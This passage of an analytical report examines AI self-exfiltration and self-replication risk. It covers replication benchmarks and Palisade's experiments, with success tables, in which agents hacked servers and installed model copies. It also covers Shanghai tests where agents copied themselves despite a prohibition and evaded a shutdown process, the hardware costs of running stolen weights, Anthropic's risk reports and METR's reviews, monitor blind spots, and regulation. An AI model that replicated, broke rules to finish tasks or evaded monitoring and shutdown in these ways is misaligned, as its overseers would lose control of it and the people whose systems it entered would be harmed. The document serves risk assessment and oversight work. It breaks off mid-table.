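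### Safeguards that depend on one another

Suppose a test has four safeguards that each fail one time in ten. If they fail independently, all four fail together once in 10,000 tests. But if staff trust the first safeguard and so relax the other three, harm can follow whenever the first fails, which is one time in ten.

Anthropic's tests were closer to the second arrangement. The company had turned off its hacking filters to measure what the models could do, which was safe only if the sandbox contained them. It later found that the filters would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. Anthropic repeated the assumption that the sandbox was sealed in the prompts, and live monitoring seemed less necessary because everything inside was fictional. In August, the company admitted that it had been relying largely on the configuration of the environment. The open internet connection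 therefore removed the main barrier and made it unsafe to go without the others.

The controls on model weights could have the same weakness. A developer may accept slow reviews of its agents' actions because an egress limit is supposed to delay any copying. If the limit is missing at one site, slow reviews become dangerous there, and the teams responsible for the reviews and the limit may not know. A written description of the controls would look the same whether or not the limit was in place.

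The developer can test its controls by trying to send a large dummy file out of every site that holds weights, without warning the staff who respond to alarms. It should repeat the test whenever the network changes, and record how fast the file leaves and how long it takes someone to stop it. To test sites in other companies' data centres, it would need their permission, which it could make a condition of delivering the model.

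## Tests of whether a copied model could keep itself running

If the controls around the weights fail, the harm depends on what the copy can do next. A copy that keeps moving to new machines can do much more than one that its host shuts down after an hour.

To keep running without human help, a copy has to obtain computers, install itself, pay for or take further resources, and avoid shutdown. Installing itself means moving a very large file intact, setting up the software that runs it, and checking that the copy works. It can avoid shutdown by hiding or by making new copies faster than people remove old ones.

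Researchers test these skills as self-replication, in which a model sets up working copies of itself on other computers. This differs from self-exfiltration because a model with published weights can replicate without escaping from anyone. Researchers often use such a model because they can give it its own weights to copy. The tests therefore provide evidence about what could happen after an escape, but little about whether a developer's barriers would prevent one.

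### RepliBench and the separate skills

RepliBench, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), is a set of 20 evaluations of the skills that self-replication requires. In one task, the model has to pass the identity checks that financial services require, and in another it has to buy computing power from a cloud provider. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, while two models available by summer 2025 succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time.

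The models were best at obtaining money and computers. They struggled to install themselves and keep their access afterwards. AISI simplified all the tasks and thought models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions. Its newest scores date from the third quarter of 2025, so they don't cover the much stronger models released since.

Scores on separate tasks also make the whole sequence look easier than it is. A model with a 60 per cent chance at each of four steps would complete all four only 13 per cent of the time if the chances were independent. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) note in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 per cent on 15 of 20 groups of tasks in the first RepliBench results. But that score counted a task as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. A model that succeeds only 7 per cent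 of the time has a 52 per cent chance of at least one success in ten. Failing an attempt has no consequences in a test, but an escaped model might give itself away with its first failure.

### Palisade's tests of copying between machines

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group, tested a longer part of the sequence as a single task. They told an agent to break into a server, copy a model onto it and start the copy. A run succeeded if the copy answered requests. Open models from the Qwen family copied their own weights. Claude and GPT models have no access to theirs, so they copied the weights of the largest Qwen model.

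The table leaves out runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model doing the copying | Runs | Took control of the server | Copied the weights | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 36 | 8 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 37 | 32 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 35 | 35 | 29 (81%) |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | 47 | 30 | 9 | 9 (19%) |
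| Qwen3.5, 35 billion parameters | 25 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6, 35 billion parameters | 31 | 25 | 4 | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters | 48 | 28 | 27 | 16 (33%) |

GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never produced a working copy in 132 runs, but GPT-5.4 did in 33 per cent of its runs.

All three Claude models took control of the server almost every time. Their improvement came from getting better at copying and installing the model, the stage where AISI had also found models weak. The smallest Qwen model did better than one more than four times its size, so size is a poor guide to this skill.

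Leaving out runs in which the model refused makes sense in a test of ability, but it raises some of the scores considerably. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, and its success rate over all 82 was 15 per cent. Refusals of requests would offer little protection if a model tried to copy itself without being asked.

The researchers also tested whether a copy could copy itself again. When copies of the largest Qwen model attacked a second server, 9 per cent of runs produced another working copy. The figure for a third server was 6 per cent. In a separate demonstration, the 27-billion-parameter model spread from one rented machine to three more, in four countries, within 2 hours and 41 minutes. It worked from a single prompt, without intervention, until the researchers stopped it.

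Air and colleagues had made much of this easy. They named the server to attack, gave it a single simple weakness, and installed none of the defences a company would normally have. The server contained login details for the agent to find, and it had suitable chips and enough disk space. The researchers think finding such machines on the internet would probably be the main bottleneck, but they did not test that step. The copies also did not have to pay for anything or evade anyone trying to remove them.

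The agents were following explicit instructions, and AISI had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously. But Air and colleagues cite earlier laboratory experiments in which some models tried to copy their weights after learning that they faced replacement or retraining.

### The Shanghai tests

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) reports a test of whether agents would copy themselves without being told to. Each agent ran as a service on a cluster, a group of machines under shared management software, and had to keep its response times healthy as requests piled up. The lab ran ten trials for each of 21 model configurations, some of which were the same model with and without extended reasoning. Ten configurations started at least one new copy in every trial, and three never did.

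These high rates are less alarming than they sound, because a human administrator would also start more copies of an overloaded service, and the lab had supplied a manual, the management commands and, where necessary, administrator rights. Starting more copies than the task needs is more worrying. Three of the Qwen configurations did this in every trial, while the Claude models never did.

The lab then told four of the models that they were not permitted to use any cluster resources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completely stopped copying itself, and OpenAI's o4-mini copied itself in 20 per cent of trials, down from 90. Claude Sonnet 4 still copied itself in every trial. The lab calls the model's behavior conservative because it never made more copies than it needed. That seems generous, since an agent that breaks a rule to finish its task is a problem even if it does so no more than necessary.

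When the lab also threatened to shut the agent down if it failed, o4-mini's rate rose from 20 to 30 per cent. The lab suggests that pressure to survive made the model more willing to break the rule. The difference is only one run out of ten, which is very weak evidence for this.

A second test, in the February update of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), came closer to measuring whether an agent could avoid shutdown. An automatic process kept removing the agent's running copies, and the agent had instructions to keep its service available. To succeed fully, it had to set up a separate service that the process would not touch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning did this in 70 per cent of trials, DeepSeek-V3 in 50 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4 in 40 per cent. Fourteen of the 21 configurations never succeeded.

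Many of the failures were due to poor strategy. One Mistral model started new copies in every trial but always put them where the process would remove them. Making a copy was therefore much easier than keeping one running, even against a simple program that did not look for where the agent had moved. All the models tested dated from mid-2025 or earlier, so newer ones might do considerably better.

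The lab accessed the proprietary models over an outside connection, so when Claude or GPT-4o "replicated", it started another copy of the agent's program while the weights stayed on the developer's servers. Every copy stayed on the lab's own cluster. The results are therefore more relevant to rogue internal deployment than to self-exfiltration. A developer's agents may well have permission to manage computing jobs, and an agent with that permission could start an unapproved copy of itself without breaking into anything.

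### Whether real networks are too hard

Outside specialists objected to alarming accounts of the Palisade results. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence describes the experiment as a series of fairly standard intrusion tasks. He says a model as powerful as Mythos could not currently replicate itself because it needs too many resources. Specialists also told the site that moving hundreds of gigabytes through a monitored company network would probably generate a lot of suspicious traffic. They worried more about criminals using agents to speed up familiar attacks.

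Air and colleagues acknowledge that their targets were easy but consider the trend more important. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption at a business school, similarly calls the system "a worm with a planner attached" (a worm is a program that spreads from computer to computer) but considers the rate of improvement new.

There is a good reason to care about the trend, which is that spreading has a threshold. On average,

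new copies per copy = attempts before shutdown × chance that an attempt succeeds

The population of copies grows if each copy leaves more than one successor on average, and dies out if each leaves fewer. To leave one successor, a copy would need about 18 attempts on average at Opus 4's success rate, but only 1.24 at Opus 4.6's. Air and colleagues report that an attempt takes 30 to 60 minutes. At an hour per attempt, the time a copy has to survive to leave one successor falls from 18 hours to about 75 minutes. A population that would have died out in 2025 could therefore grow in 2026, if real servers were as easy to enter as the ones in the test.

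Not every attempt would reach a suitable and poorly defended server, so the real threshold is higher. If only one in a hundred did, a copy as good as Opus 4.6 would have to survive for about five days. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder, which would give the copy enough time. But that figure comes from ordinary intrusions, and the owner of an expensive AI server would probably notice much sooner that another program was using all its chips.

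A rising score on an easy test does not measure how fast models are improving on hard networks. The July 2026 incidents are better evidence. Two months after the Palisade results came out, OpenAI's agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers and took control of part of OpenAI's own research network. These incidents weaken the argument that real companies' networks would keep such agents out. The objections about installing and sustaining a large model remain strong, because the agents did neither, and Hugging Face removed them about two days after they first ran commands on its servers.

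### The hardware a stolen model needs

A model runs fast only if its weights fit in the memory of the chips that run it. The chips that Air and colleagues used hold 80 gigabytes each. A two-terabyte model would fill 25 of them and would need extra memory while running. The chips also need very fast links because each has to pass its results to others for every fragment of text.

The table uses the rental prices that Air and colleagues give, which come to $1 to $2 an hour for the single chip in the first row and $2.50 to $4 an hour for each chip in the other rows. The last three models are illustrations.

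| Model | Chips needed | Rent for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters | 1 | $700–1,400 |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | 2 | $3,600–5,800 |
| Two-terabyte model compressed fourfold | 7 | $13,000–20,000 |
| Two-terabyte model | 25 | $45,000–72,000 |
| Five-terabyte model | 63 | $113,000–181,000 |

A government or a large criminal group could easily pay any of these amounts. An escaped model on its own would have to earn or steal the money every month, and a new customer renting dozens of linked chips is likely to attract the provider's attention. Hijacking linked chips is also difficult, because far fewer owners have a suitable group of linked machines than have a single machine with one good chip.

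Compression helps an attacker less with running a model than with stealing it, because the attacker has to unpack heavily compressed weights before using them. To save memory while the model is running, the attacker has to store each weight less precisely in a form that the chips can use directly, which usually makes the model somewhat worse. The attacker needs fewer chips if each has more memory, and falling prices make chips cheaper to rent.

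In October 2026, Anthropic tested how well a small model could run without a data centre. Its researchers split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, the model worked, but slowly.

This method would be much less practical for a frontier model. At the same ratio, a model with two trillion parameters would need about 1,150 boxes. If each box were available 99.9 per cent of the time, all 15 would be working 98.5 per cent of the time, but all 1,150 only about 32 per cent. Spare boxes would help, but the model's intermediate results would also have to pass through many more slow home connections.

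Small models are a more realistic concern. Anthropic planted a worm in a simulated network of eight machines. Nolan reports that GLM-5.2, a larger open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. Smaller models completed individual steps but could not combine them. When small models left notes for later copies, their success rate at setting up a model rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, estimate that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer will match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if the past rate of improvement continues. They expect such a model to spread slowly, with copies doubling over days, but to be hard to shut down because it would have no central point.

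Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, replied that the experiment was "engineered to succeed". He pointed out that Anthropic's software had started the agents, that their instructions told them to spread, and that the target machines required no login. These are fair reasons not to treat the result as a forecast for real devices. However, many cheap household devices have poor security, so removing the login was less artificial than it would have been for a company's servers.

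An escaped frontier model might not need to run at full size to take advantage of this. Air and colleagues suggest that it could train a smaller model to imitate it (distillation) or use a different model that is easier to host. Either would probably be less capable than the original. But a frontier model could improve an open model's chances by writing better software and instructions for it. These would be a few kilobytes, which no practical egress limit could stop, and the frontier model's own weights would never have to leave the developer.

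## Anthropic's case that the risk is low, and METR's reviews of it

Anthropic publishes a rating of the risk that its models' misaligned actions will lead to a catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated this risk very low but not fully negligible for the models of summer 2025. Anthropic kept that rating for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and raised it to "low" for newer models in August. METR agreed with the conclusion each time, but by October its main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

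The rating covers eight pathways, none of which is a catastrophe in itself. Anthropic treats an escape as something that could make a later catastrophe more likely, so its argument covers both whether the model could escape and what an escaped copy could do.

### The February argument on self-exfiltration

In this pathway, Opus 4.6 exfiltrates weights and then keeps a copy running by paying for or stealing computing power. Anthropic gave five reasons why this was unlikely to end in catastrophe and rated how much each contributed to its confidence.

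| Reason | Weight | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of internal use | Moderate | The model would very probably reveal its plan in its written reasoning, and would fail visibly more often than it succeeded |
| Lack of inclination | Moderate | Tests found no hidden goals that would lead it to try |
| Limited stakes | Moderate | A copy would have less potential to cause catastrophic harm than most other pathways |
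| Extra security on the weights | Weak | Some measures exist specifically to stop anyone copying the weights out |
| Weak ability to fund itself | Weak | The copy might shut down for lack of money or because of technical errors |

The low weight for security is surprising, because the egress limits and access controls would still work against a model that was trying to exfiltrate itself. Anthropic relied more on its belief that the model did not have that goal. It did not explain the low weight, though it had designed these controls mainly against human thieves. Employees may notice a job that uses unusual bandwidth, so the egress limits also support the monitoring, which has a higher weight.

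Monitoring has few chances to catch an escape before it happens, because a model might need only a few suspicious actions to copy itself out. Keeping the copy running would take many more, but those would happen on outside machines that Anthropic doesn't monitor. By April, Anthropic had lowered the weight it gave monitoring on this pathway to weak.

Anthropic's argument about inclination also includes the point that an escaped copy of Opus 4.6 would have to be persuaded to cooperate. Anthropic thought that if the model ever tried to escape, the cause would probably be some very unusual situation and not a lasting goal. The copy would start up outside that situation and behave like an ordinary Claude. But a model that had already moved several terabytes could easily send a few kilobytes of persuasive text with them. The copy's cooperation also matters less if criminals find it. Anthropic pointed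 out that they could steal the weights from an outside server with weaker security than Anthropic's, even if the model accomplished nothing there.

A human attacker could also weaken the argument by planting instructions in the training data. The model would then need to do less planning itself, so monitors would have less to read. Anthropic acknowledged this limitation but expected that the model would still have to adapt the plan to circumstances the attacker had not foreseen, and might do so badly.

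Much of this case relied on Opus 4.6's limited capabilities. In an internal survey, none of 16 staff members thought better tools could enable it to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic still said its case for ruling out that level of autonomy was weaker than for any previous model, and it expected models to cross the threshold in the near future. It also warned that a large change in capabilities, safeguards or alignment findings could substantially raise the risk.

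### Whether catching an attempt would outweigh a success

Anthropic added that the reduction in risk from catching Claude in the act "arguably outweighs the potential damage from its succeeding". This is plausible because a failed escape would be unusually clear evidence of dangerous misalignment, and Anthropic would have it while its models were still fairly weak. The company could withdraw the model, look for the cause and try to avoid the same problem in a more capable successor.

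Whether an attempt would reduce risk on balance depends on the chance of catching it. If that chance is q, the benefit of catching the model is B and the harm from a successful escape is H, an attempt reduces risk on average when

q × B > (1 − q) × H

With a 60 per cent chance of detection, this holds as long as the harm is less than 1.5 times the benefit. The earlier estimate for five suspicious actions under February's monitoring was a 38 per cent chance, at which the harm has to be less than about 0.6 times the benefit. More capable models are likely to be harder to catch and more dangerous once they escape, so even if the comparison supported Anthropic's claim in February, it may not for later models.

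The benefit also depends on staff understanding what they have caught. OpenAI's responders let a suspicious run continue in June 2026, but the later attack on Hugging Face led OpenAI and Anthropic to make large changes.

Anthropic meant its claim to hold even without strong controls aimed at this pathway, but that should not be a reason to do without them. A barrier that blocks the copying and records the attempt would give Anthropic the same warning without the risk of losing the weights.

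### A model that stays inside

Anthropic assessed persistent rogue internal deployment as a separate pathway, and found fewer reasons for confidence.

| | Self-exfiltration | Persistent rogue internal deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned actions needed | Few, highly complex | A moderate number, highly complex |
| Lack of inclination | Moderate | Moderate |
| Monitoring of the model | Moderate | Weak |
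| Other factors | Limited stakes (moderate); security on the weights and weak ability to fund itself (both weak) | Monitoring of computing use (weak) |

The rogue deployment could be a complete copy of the model running on its own chips, or a program with special access to model servers that Anthropic already runs. To make a copy, the weights would move only within the company's network, where fast transfers to new servers are routine. The program would not need to move the weights, because it would send text to a server and get text back, like any other program that uses the model.

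An egress limit is therefore no obstacle to either form, and the model doesn't need to find or pay for a server.

Anthropic's remaining protection is that somebody may notice the computing power being used. Chips suitable for running models are scarce and valuable, so many employees might investigate if they found some being used without explanation. Fewer would notice unwanted traffic from a program with special access, and Anthropic expected them to notice only high volumes.

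A rogue deployment could be very small. A two-terabyte model would fill 25 chips, or 0.025 per cent of a fleet of 100,000. A single agent writing 100 tokens a second would produce about 8.6 million tokens a day. That is less than a thousandth of one per cent of the output of a service that produces a trillion tokens a day, and ordinary demand varies by far more than this from hour to hour. Staff would be more likely to find the agent by checking that every program with special access has an owner and a purpose.

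Anthropic also had reasons to be less worried about this pathway. It thought a rogue deployment would be a significant danger only if the deployment could keep operating effectively, and it counted any lasting less than a few days as a form of targeted sabotage. A long-running agent would have to avoid safeguards that Anthropic had not yet planned when the agent started. Anthropic could also switch the agent off, which it could not do with a copy on someone else's computer.

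Rogue deployment may still be harder for a developer to handle, because the developer has to find it before shutting it down. Until then, the model could use its position to weaken monitoring or reach other models' weights. Anthropic accepted that even one successful launch of a rogue deployment could have serious consequences. If a developer strengthens its egress limits but neglects its internal permissions, a misaligned model trying to avoid oversight has more reason to stay inside the developer's systems.

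### The August argument and covert capabilities

Anthropic's second risk report covered its models as of 15 July 2026. The most capable were Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. Axios reported that the company used both heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and that it had no plans to release Model 2.

Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, it attributed the change to increased uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. In thezvi's reading, the arguments in the August report still pointed to a very low risk, and Anthropic chose the higher rating out of caution. If so, the increase reflects doubt about the argument as a whole rather than about any one pathway. Anthropic had not yet concluded that the incidents in its own tests involved misalignment.

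Anthropic organised the August argument by kind of misalignment. For each kind, it considered how likely the misalignment was, how much harm it would cause, and how much of that harm the safeguards would fail to prevent. Multiplying these gives the expected harm.

| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's view of the risk | Whether safeguards would prevent catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Known, because staff have seen it | Expected harm is low | Likely |
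| Unknown, in a wide range of situations | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, only in particular situations | Expected harm is low | Likely |

These judgements rely heavily on the report's first claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic uses this term for a model's ability to deliberately undermine the oversight the company uses to evaluate it and limit the harm it does. According to thezvi's summary, the evidence is that the models are bad at reasoning without writing it down, at leaving their aims out of what they write, at disguising their actions and at misbehaving selectively.

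A lack of evidence of dangerous behavior is fairly reassuring if the claim is true, because a model with bad aims would probably have revealed them. If the claim is false, that lack of evidence is much less informative, misalignment is more likely, and the safeguards are less likely to stop it.

Some invented numbers illustrate how much this can matter. Suppose that a model without strong covert capabilities has a 1 per cent chance of being dangerously misaligned, and that safeguards would then have a 10 per cent chance of failing to contain it, which gives a risk of 0.1 per cent. For a model with strong covert capabilities, the chances are 10 and 80 per cent, which gives a risk of 8 per cent. If Anthropic is 95 per cent sure that its models lack such capabilities, the overall risk is about 0.5 per cent, and four-fifths of it comes from the 5 per cent chance that Anthropic is wrong. Better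 safeguards against models that cannot hide their intentions could therefore reduce the total by only about a fifth at most.

The February report had used similar evidence about reasoning and deception, but as one of several supports for its conclusions. By August more of the argument depended on that evidence, and Mythos 5.1's strong results on undetected side tasks soon weakened it.

### How Anthropic expects to stop reversible harm

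For harm that staff can undo, such as sabotaged code or a backdoor, Anthropic's argument has four steps. A model that does dangerous things will probably do them several times. Many of these attempts will happen where monitors are running. The monitors will detect at least one, and staff will respond in time to prevent a catastrophe.

The chain can be weaker than any of its steps. If each of the four steps held 90 per cent of the time, given that the earlier ones had held, the whole chain would hold 66 per cent of the time.

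Repeated attempts are likely if the misalignment comes from a general habit, such as recklessness in pursuing a task. If a model instead waited for one excellent opportunity, the first step of the argument would fail. Anthropic limits the argument to misalignment that it already knows about or that appears only in particular situations. It doesn't apply the argument to a model with hidden bad aims across many situations, which would have the most reason to wait. For such a model, Anthropic claims only that safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophe.

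The second step depends on where the attempts happen. If monitors cover 80 per cent of the places where agents work, five attempts in randomly chosen places would all go unmonitored only 0.03 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent if all five happened in the same place. An agent usually repeats itself in the same place, because it keeps working on the same task with the same tools. The agent that started others without permission checks, for example, belonged to an employee whose AI use Anthropic neither logged nor monitored.

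Monitors can fail to detect attacks if they miss the same type every time. thezvi also warns that dangerous misalignment may look much like the milder kinds that Anthropic already detects and tolerates. An agent that bypasses a permission check to finish its task leaves similar evidence to one that does so to gain access for later. Even if the monitor correctly flags both, staff may treat the dangerous case as another example of over-persistence.

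That would break the last step, as happened at OpenAI in June. Anthropic does not require perfect detection, because one clear case can lead staff to search for the others, but only if they decide it is serious enough.

### Harm that Anthropic could not undo

The chain is of little use against a successful escape, because later detections cannot bring the weights back. Anthropic therefore makes a separate argument about irreversible threats, and concludes that safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm from them too. According to thezvi, Anthropic first narrows these threats to self-exfiltration and persistent rogue internal deployment, then argues that it would catch either one and be able to limit the harm.

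Anthropic could still turn off its own machines in a rogue deployment. Including rogue deployment makes sense if the model could do lasting damage before anyone detected it, for example by copying weights out or tampering with the training of later models.

thezvi is not convinced that Anthropic could reliably stop a future model from exfiltrating itself. He also rejects the idea that the harm would probably be limited afterwards, and sees no reason to assume that an escape by Model 2 would not be quite bad. He suspects that part of the argument depends on how much harm counts as catastrophic. An escaped copy might spend months breaking into companies without meeting that definition, and the claim about catastrophe would still be correct.

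His objections seem stronger for the period after an escape than for the barriers before it. Anthropic has real controls on its weights, and a model would need to get past several of them, but outsiders cannot judge how good they are because Anthropic has redacted its caveats on several. After an escape, the argument depends on how badly a copy would manage on its own. Anthropic gave self-funding little weight in February, and self-replication tests since then have shown rapid improvement in installing copies, though not in keeping a large model running.

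### METR's October review

On 20 October 2026, METR published its review of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophic harm was low. They based this mainly on the limits of the models' capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

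They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. Examples that appeared only in the internal version of the report led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The doubt about Anthropic's methods may matter most for later models. Suppose the methods produce a rating of "low" 90 per cent of the time when the risk is low and 60 per cent of the time when it is high. Someone who began with a 20 per cent suspicion that the risk was high should lower it only to about 14 per cent after reading a "low" rating. The rating would be more informative if the methods produced it less often when the risk was high.

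METR's reason for agreeing is also temporary. If models' limited capabilities are the main protection, each more capable model weakens it, whereas good safeguards or reliable alignment might carry over to later models. The risk of self-exfiltration could therefore rise even if Anthropic kept all its current controls.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report and could not independently test the monitors or the controls on the weights. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact the text, but it made no redactions. METR made minor changes after feedback from the company but did not change any of its conclusions.

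### What METR had found before, and what it found next

METR had more material for its review of the pilot report in 2025. According to METR (2025), Anthropic supplied non-public evidence in writing and verbally, and both documents went through several revisions. METR agreed with the pilot report's conclusion.

In March, METR (2026) reviewed a separate sabotage report on Opus 4.6 that was nearly identical to the sabotage section of the February risk report. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it considered several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. Its main disagreement was with the alignment assessment, the tests behind Anthropic's belief that the model lacked dangerous goals. METR thought the model's awareness of being tested might have made the results less reliable. It also knew of some minor misaligned behavior that the assessment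 had missed, and suspected there might be more.

METR recommended closer study of evaluation awareness and of misaligned reasoning that a model disguises. Both affect monitoring as well as testing. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning loses much of its advantage if the model can disguise that reasoning. The February argument included the assumption that a model planning an escape would make this obvious in its reasoning.

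METR (2026) judged Opus 4.6's capabilities partly from its own measurement of the model's time horizon, so it did not have to rely entirely on Anthropic's tests. A time horizon is the length of software task a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need.

METR's confidence in March came partly from Opus 4.6's weeks of public use without a major incident. This was reasonable evidence at the time, although Anthropic later discovered that an early version of the model had broken into a real system in January. Model 2 has no such public record because only Anthropic's staff use it, so evidence about its behavior has to come from the company's own monitoring, which METR now considers weaker than it appears.

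Anthropic has mostly responded to METR with revisions. It gave METR a changed version of the sabotage report on 3 March, and METR reviewed that version too. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, and wrote a second review after Anthropic planned changes. These exchanges improved the published argument but did not in themselves make the models or the monitors safer.

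METR had much better access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. Anthropic shared a private version of the August report and extensive other data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Skill at research is different from skill at escaping or hiding, so this does not refute the claim about covert capabilities. But it suggests that limited capabilities may soon stop being a good reason for confidence.

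Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outside reviews cannot solve the problem just by checking companies' claims, because the claims are too general and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. She wants companies and outside investigators to produce far more concrete evidence and to publish as much of it as possible. Other developers could then copy methods that work, independent scientists could form their own views, and the public could judge whether the evaluators did a good job.

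Anthropic's ratings illustrate her complaint, because it gives no probabilities for "very low" or "low" that could be checked against later events. But if Anthropic published everything, later models could learn the monitors' weaknesses from it. A reviewer with full access may be the best substitute for publishing those details, provided the reviewer can also report what it thinks of them.

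## What laws and company policies require

METR could examine Anthropic's evidence only because Anthropic chose to share it. The European Union and three US states now require developers to give authorities some information of this kind. The EU's rules mention self-exfiltration by name. The state laws mention exfiltration of weights, but in most cases a developer must report it only if somebody is hurt.

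### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations has such risk. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice drafted by independent experts, sets out one way to meet those duties. The drafters assumed that the duties would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. Signing is voluntary, but according to Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's general purpose AI code*, a developer that does not sign must find another way to show that it complies with the Act.

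Signatories must assess each model for four specified risks. One is loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model. A signatory may develop, sell or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Unlike Anthropic's definition of insider threats, the code's covers hostile operations by AI models, such as self-exfiltration, as well as by people.

The code also lists specific safeguards. The one aimed at self-exfiltration is a sandbox around the model, such as a virtual machine. Others would hinder both a thief and a model: a register of every device that stores the weights, alerts when someone copies them to an unmanaged device, and limits on the rate of output. The code sets no figure for the output limit, so even a limit far too high to protect the weights might count. Signatories may substitute other measures that achieve the same objectives.

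Each signatory decides which attackers its security should stop, but these must include a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. The draft SL5 standard assumes a budget roughly a thousand times as large. A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than some model that anyone can download. This exemption makes sense for theft, since a thief could download the better model instead, but it makes less sense for self-exfiltration, since an escaped model could do harm even if better models are available.

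### Three state laws built around published plans

California, New York and Illinois regulate developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) cites projections that about 30 models will exceed 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

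| Rules | In force | Deadline for a first incident report | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, under the AI Act | Enforcement since August 2026 | 5 days for self-exfiltration | 3% of yearly sales |
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
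| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027; safety plans and audits from January 2028 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) was the model for the other two laws. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer "by internal or external parties". It must also cover catastrophic risks from the developer's own use of its models, such as a model getting around oversight. Large developers send the state a confidential summary of their assessments of internal use, normally every three months.

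The law does not require an egress limit, a sandbox or any other particular control. An analysis for the California State Assembly called an earlier draft "light-touch" because developers only had to explain whether and how they managed the risks. But a developer that publishes a plan can be fined for breaking it. This gives companies a reason to write vague plans. A company that promises "appropriate network controls" is much less likely to be fined for raising its egress limit than one that promises a specific limit.

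New York's law may allow less vagueness. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, in the amended text introduced in January 2026, requires large developers to describe "in detail" how they handle nearly the same ten subjects. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, adds a requirement for annual audits. From 2028, large developers must hire an auditor with no financial interest in the company and give it unredacted versions of what they publish under the law. The auditor assesses the company's internal controls and whether the company has complied with the law and its own framework. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days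 of receiving it. An audit could reveal that a promised control is missing at one site, but not necessarily that the control is too weak, because the law doesn't specify how strong controls must be.

The state penalties are small for large developers. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.005 per cent of a year's sales, while the EU's maximum would be $600 million. The state penalties apply only to large developers, although smaller ones must also report incidents.

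### What the companies' own policies cover

The state laws make the commitments in a company's framework enforceable, so their wording matters more than it did when they were purely voluntary. Crowell & Moring report that OpenAI endorsed SB 315 and released a Frontier Governance Framework, designed to match the three laws, on the day the bill passed the Illinois House.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all first used a trigger based on a model's ability to escape or copy itself, but later replaced it.

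| Company | Original trigger | Closest trigger in a later version | What the later trigger requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Early signs of autonomous replication (2023) | Ability to automate an entry-level researcher's work (2024) | ASL-3 security, and a case that the company has dealt with the risks from misaligned goals |
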